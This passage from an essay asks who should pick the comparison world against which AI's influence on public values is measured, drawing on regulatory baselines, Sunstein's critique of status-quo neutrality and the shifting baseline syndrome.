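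Courts have a different weakness. They mostly hear one dispute at a time. A judge can decide whether a chatbot misled a particular woman about her marriage, but if chatbots make a whole country value marriage less, it isn't clear who could sue.

Legislatures may have the best claim to choose the comparison world. Choosing one partly means deciding which influences on the public deserve attention, and voters can remove legislators who decide badly. But the baseline would be used to judge AI's effect on those same voters' values. A party that owes its majority to opinions people picked up from AI won't want to choose a baseline that reveals this. Legislatures are also slow. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *Full-Stack Alignment* that regulation and democratic feedback take years or decades, while technology changes quickly. And legislators often avoid the choice by using vague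 language. The AI Act refers to decisions people "would not have otherwise taken" but doesn't define the alternative. Similarly, the governments that adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015 promised to limit warming above "pre-industrial levels" without saying when those were.

Climate scientists filled that gap. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change mostly uses the average temperature from 1850 to 1900, because by then people were measuring temperatures across enough of the globe. British factories had been burning coal for decades, so the period isn't really pre-industrial, but the panel estimates that the world had warmed by only about 0.1 degrees since 1750. The convenient choice therefore did little harm. With AI and values, a convenient choice could matter much more. Experts may prefer a baseline without persuasive uses of AI simply because they can run trials on persuasion. Some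 of them also work for AI companies, and others have built careers on warning about AI.

A citizens' assembly avoids some of these interests. Organisers pick ordinary people at random, roughly in proportion to the population, and give them time to hear evidence and debate it. From 2016, Ireland convened 99 such people to discuss abortion and other issues. They recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, and in 2018 two thirds of voters agreed to remove it from the constitution. An assembly on AI could hear from both the company and its critic. However, whoever writes the briefing papers can steer the assembly, and so could a chatbot if members ask it to explain the papers. The assembly's size also matters when opinion is close. If 53 per cent of the public would choose a world without AI as the baseline, a random assembly of 99 would have a majority against it more than one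 time in four.

### What users want

The remaining candidates are the users, who claim that they should decide what counts as tampering because the minds are theirs. This is quite persuasive for a user's own assistant. She could ask it to compare her present opinions with a record from before she started using it, or ask it not to make the comparison. But she can't choose the baseline for everybody else, and she might be an unreliable judge of her own case, like the conspiracy theorist Bob, who approves of what converted him once he has been converted.

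Some evidence on what people want comes from PRISM, a survey of 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. It asked them to describe in a few sentences how an AI model should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted the answers by the values they mentioned and found that 265 people, or 18 per cent, objected to AI being biased or trying to influence users. Only 12 wanted this, and five had mixed views. Some objectors wanted to make up their own minds. Others distrusted whoever made the AI and complained of various slants, including "woke/liberal" and Western ones.

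More than 18 per cent of people may dislike AI's influence, since nobody asked them about it directly and four in five didn't bring it up. The category also mixes a dislike of influence with a dislike of bias, and two people who read the same sample of answers agreed only moderately on how to classify them. Probably more than 12 respondents wanted influence. One wanted AI to "encourage people to care about others", and another wanted it to guide everyone in a way that helps society, but Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale discuss both under friendliness. People may not regard it as influence when AI promotes something they already approve of.

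We also can't tell from the survey which comparison world its respondents would choose. Many asked for AI to be "neutral" or "impartial", which suggests they want to end up with the opinions they would have reached without it. But those opinions depend on what each person would have done instead, such as asking a brother or reading a newspaper.

### How governments already imagine a world without a measure

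Officials routinely have to describe what would happen if they did nothing. In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget tells agencies how in Circular A-4. The 2003 version defines the baseline as the best estimate of how the world would look without the proposed rule. Agencies have to allow for changes in markets, other regulations and how well people obey them.

Under the circular, agencies should also consider several baselines when more than one is reasonable and the choice makes a big difference. Its example is a 1998 rule on how to dispose of PCBs, toxic chemicals once common in electrical equipment. The existing rule dated from 1979, but the Environmental Protection Agency had since relaxed its enforcement. The agency therefore compared the new rule with the old one both as written and as officials applied it. The relaxed practice had been saving more than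 $500 million a year, so the new rule's estimated effect depended heavily on whether the baseline included that practice.

A related problem arises when Congress orders an agency to act and the agency writes a rule to carry out the order. Measured against the world before Congress acted, the analysis includes everything Congress ordered, while measured against the world afterward, it includes only what the agency added. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023), the 2003 circular lets agencies use the second baseline for the parts of a rule they have discretion over, and a 2023 draft recommended concentrating on those parts. The choice resembles the one between asking what AI has done to a country and asking what one company's design has done, given that AI was coming anyway.

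The 2003 version is back in force. The Biden administration issued a new circular in November 2023, and it applied to proposed rules from March 2024. The Trump Administration's *Executive Order 14192* (2025) instructed the budget office to revoke the new circular and reinstate the old one. The office did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, still treats the newer version as rescinded.

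The two administrations mostly disagreed about parts of the analysis other than the baseline. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) lists the main changes in the Biden version, which included giving future benefits more weight and counting the effects of climate change abroad. These changes generally made regulation look better, and opponents of strict regulation objected. Both versions still began from a world without the proposed rule. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that rival parties can share a definition of the baseline while disagreeing about the rest of the calculation. But they agreed on this baseline for rules in general, without already knowing what result it would give.

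American environmental law has a similar idea, but its meaning is less settled. Before a federal agency approves a project, it normally has to consider a "no action" alternative. In 1981 guidance, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality interpreted this phrase in two ways. No action means no road if the proposal is to build one, but it means that logging continues as before if the proposal is to revise the plan for a forest where loggers are already at work. Aviation & Airport Development Law adds that people often confuse the no-action alternative with the baseline. The no-action alternative describes what would happen if the agency did not approve the project, which helps the agency choose between options, while the baseline describes the environment that the project would affect.

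The Council on Environmental Quality rescinded its environmental review regulations in 2025, so agencies now rely on their own procedures. But the underlying law still mentions the no-action alternative, which Congress included when it amended the law in 2023. For AI, the two readings of "no action" would give very different results. With a chatbot that nobody has released yet, no action would mean keeping it off the market. In a country that has used chatbots for years, it would mean letting people go on using them, and the baseline would include everything the chatbots had already done to public values.

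The European Commission follows the same general approach. Under its Better Regulation guidelines of November 2021, officials should compare a proposed law with what would happen if the EU adopted no new policy, including the effects of existing laws and of trends already under way. The guidelines are instructions for Commission staff and aren't legally binding.

All these rules are designed for someone about to make a decision. Their baseline leaves out the next measure and keeps everything before it, which makes sense for a minister but not for a historian. They can also miss damage that builds up slowly. *Considering Cumulative Effects Under NEPA*, a handbook for American officials, warns that the worst environmental harm may come from many small actions over time, and notes that decisions by more than 400 agencies may affect a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta. Marginal risk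 clauses for AI systems have the same weakness.

No AI developer or government seems to have published a baseline for public values. In its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI forbids them to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to respect people's ability to reason for themselves. These documents limit how a chatbot may influence people, but they don't describe what the public would have valued without it. A company could therefore follow such rules fully without knowing how far its product had changed public opinion.

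### Whether any baseline is neutral

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's 1987 article "Lochner's Legacy" gives the best-known argument against treating the status quo as a neutral baseline. The article is about American constitutional law, but its argument also applies to people who hope to avoid choosing a comparison world by using the world before AI, the obvious candidate for a baseline that favours nobody.

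In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakers to sixty hours of work a week. Critics usually say the judges interfered in a matter for elected politicians. Sunstein thought the judges' deeper mistake was to treat the existing distribution of wealth and bargaining power as natural. Leaving it alone then looks neutral, and a law that helps bakers looks like taking sides. But the bakery owner's position also depended on law, since courts enforced his property rights and contracts. In 1937 the Court upheld a minimum wage for women in Washington State and described the lack of one as effectively a subsidy for bad employers. On Sunstein's reading, the Court had stopped treating the existing distribution as the neutral starting point.

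Before AI, advertisers, school boards, newspaper owners and bishops had already shaped people's values. Requiring AI to leave those values as they would otherwise have been keeps these older influences in place. That may be a good idea, but it isn't neutral. The same is true of using today's AI as the baseline and asking only how the next model changes people's values.

Under Sunstein's argument, we can still measure a baseline, but we can't treat it as the proper level of support just because it is what we would get by leaving things alone. The argument also doesn't make all baselines equally good. Someone who takes the world without AI as a standard has to defend that choice with reasons, just as someone who removes only the persuasion she thinks wrongful does.

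### When AI has already influenced the choosers

AI may already have changed the values of anyone who might choose the comparison world, including what they regard as normal. This could affect which world they choose.

Suppose a country votes every twenty years on its official comparison world. At the first vote, 60 per cent of people think advice from a chatbot is an outside influence, so they choose a world without AI. By the second vote, people are used to asking chatbots about everything, and 60 per cent think such advice is as ordinary as a conversation with a neighbour. They think only deliberate persuasion needs monitoring, so they choose a world without persuasive uses of AI. In the smacking example, the official estimate of AI's effect would drop from 10 points to 4, although no parent had changed their mind about smacking.

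AI could also push the choice the other way. If chatbots annoy people enough, voters may want to blame them and choose the baseline that gives the largest estimate of AI's effect. So we can't correct for this influence by assuming that the official figure is always too low.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. People who get everything they ask for may therefore still lack control if they have lost the ability to decide what to ask for. Similarly, a public that chooses its own baseline may have less control than it seems to if AI systems have already made one baseline feel natural.

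The influence grows as people forget what came before. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described this in 1995 as the "shifting baseline syndrome". Each generation of scientists, he wrote, treats the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measures later losses from there. The next generation starts with fewer fish and treats that as normal. Over a century a species can nearly vanish without any generation noticing more than a modest decline. Pauly mentioned a colleague's grandfather who was annoyed in the 1920s when bluefin tuna got caught in his nets between Denmark and Sweden, where there was later no tuna fishery.

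A 2005 study by Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues found the same pattern among fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest named about five times as many depleted species as the youngest, and four times as many fishing grounds that had once been good. The young fishers had never seen the sea before these losses.

Something similar could happen with values. Suppose AI shifts opinion on some question by half a point a year, adults are spread evenly between ages 20 and 80, and each judges change by what seemed normal when they were 20. AI will have shifted opinion by 30 points after 60 years and by 60 points after 120 years, but at both times the average adult will have noticed a shift of only 15 points.

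The comparison with fish understates the problem in one respect. A young fisher who learns how many tuna there used to be will probably agree that something has gone wrong, because he wants tuna too. But a young woman who learns that people once thought it sad to confide in software may conclude that they were prejudiced. She might be right, just as the father who gave up smacking on a chatbot's advice may have been right to stop.

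Even if AI has influenced a panel of heavy users, the panel can still work out correctly how many people would oppose smacking in a world without AI. The greater danger is that it won't think to study that world, or will picture it badly. People who have never lived without chatbots may forget about the helpline and imagine that parents in such a world would have nobody to turn to.

### Attempts to get out of the circle

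The simplest reply is to fix the baseline before AI has had time to influence the choice and before anyone knows the results. Großmann recommends something similar for alignment targets and compares it to negligence law, where courts judge a person by what she could have known when she acted, not by how things turned out. This would at least stop the company, the critic and the campaigner from each choosing a baseline after seeing the results.

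If the country had kept the 50 per cent of 2022 as its baseline, it would have blamed AI for the generational change as well. It should instead have fixed the description of the comparison world and let researchers work out later what people there would think. But nobody in 2022 could have foreseen every kind of AI the description should cover. Recommender systems had also been influencing people for years by then, so 2022 was already late to fix a baseline.

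If the baseline could never change, a public stuck with a bad definition from 2022 would also lose some control, which in Chin and colleagues' account includes being able to reset one's goals. But if people can revise the definition, AI can influence the revision. Delaying every revision by ten years would make it harder for a company to arrange a convenient definition for its next product, though it would do little about an influence that works over a lifetime.

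Old records could help counter forgetting. Pauly wanted fisheries scientists to take old anecdotes and accounts of catches seriously, and we have better records than that for values. The General Social Survey has asked Americans since 1986 whether a child sometimes needs "a good, hard spanking". A citizens' assembly that saw those answers would know that people haven't always thought as they do now.

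But a record of past values doesn't show how they would have changed without AI. Officials in the United States face the same problem when oil spills into a river. Under the law on natural resource damage, they compare the river's present condition with the condition it would be in today if the spill had not happened. Joint Assessment Team's *Baseline* (2003), a presentation on these rules, points out that this may differ from the river's condition before the spill, because other, permitted activities may have changed it since. If a lawful dam upstream would have halved the number of fish anyway, the polluter doesn't have to replace that half. Likewise, to use the 1986 survey, we would have to estimate how much everything else has changed parents' minds since. There are also no old records on questions that nobody thought to ask, such as whether a chatbot should comfort a grieving child.

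Another approach is to act only when several baselines give the same result, so that no single party can win by choosing the world it likes. This is stricter than Circular A-4, which only asks agencies to look at more than one baseline. In the earlier example, the baselines give different results under the 60 per cent rule for family-advice chatbots, so the chatbots would have to say nothing about smacking.

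That result favours people who are content with things as they are, though it may seem cautious. If the law had instead required chatbots to condemn smacking unless every baseline showed less than 60 per cent support, the same disagreement between baselines would have required them to condemn it. Someone therefore has to choose what happens when the baselines disagree, and Sunstein would presumably object to calling either choice neutral. Someone must also decide which baselines are on the list. A company that wants to block a rule needs to add only one world in which the rule would fail. Requiring the baselines to agree could work well if a trusted body first agreed on a short list, but that body would then have most of the power.

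The last reply is to stop looking for the right baseline and accept the result of a fair procedure. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling defend a similar approach to AI alignment in "A Matter of Principle?" (2025). They argue that it isn't enough for an AI system to follow its user's intentions or to be helpful, honest and harmless, because these standards don't justify its behaviour to other people it affects. They think no single doctrine can provide that justification in a society where people disagree deeply about what is valuable, so AI should follow principles that come from a process that treats people's claims fairly. In "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues similarly want everyone with a relevant stake to negotiate and agree on the standards for AI systems, and they expect these standards to differ by role.

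This applies quite well to baselines. People who disagree about whether AI's influence is good might still agree that the company shouldn't choose the comparison alone. If Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right about roles, the public could also choose one comparison world for a tutor and another for a campaign chatbot. Even people who wanted a different baseline would have a reason to accept the result, which they wouldn't have if the company had picked it.

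Großmann thinks the proposal is more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but objects that it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. This objection is stronger here than usual because treating participants fairly doesn't remove an influence they all share, so a fair process can still give a result that AI has shaped.

The philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. In experiments that Laura Weidinger, Iason Gabriel and others published in 2023, people who didn't know whether they would be well or badly off in a game wanted an AI assistant to help the worst off more often than people who did know. People would probably also choose a comparison world more impartially if they didn't know whether they would be the company or its critic. But the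 veil would hide only their interests. They would still have grown up with chatbots, and their sense of what is normal would be unchanged.

We can't remove AI's influence from the participants' views before they begin without first choosing a comparison world ourselves. Edelman and colleagues discuss proposals to "launder" preferences by correcting them for bias, addiction or missing information, and argue that each one relies on an outside judgement about what counts as a distortion. The difficulty is worse with AI, because to find out which views the participants owe to it, we would have to compare their views with those they would have held in a world without AI, and the participants are there to decide which world that should be.

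Organisers could still make a modest check by running two assemblies, one of people who use AI all day and one of people who hardly use it, and giving both the same evidence. If both assemblies chose the same comparison world, the participants' own use of AI probably had little effect on the choice. If they chose different ones, the cause might be AI use, but it might also be age or temperament. The check would also miss any influence that reaches both groups, since people who avoid chatbots still talk to people who use them.
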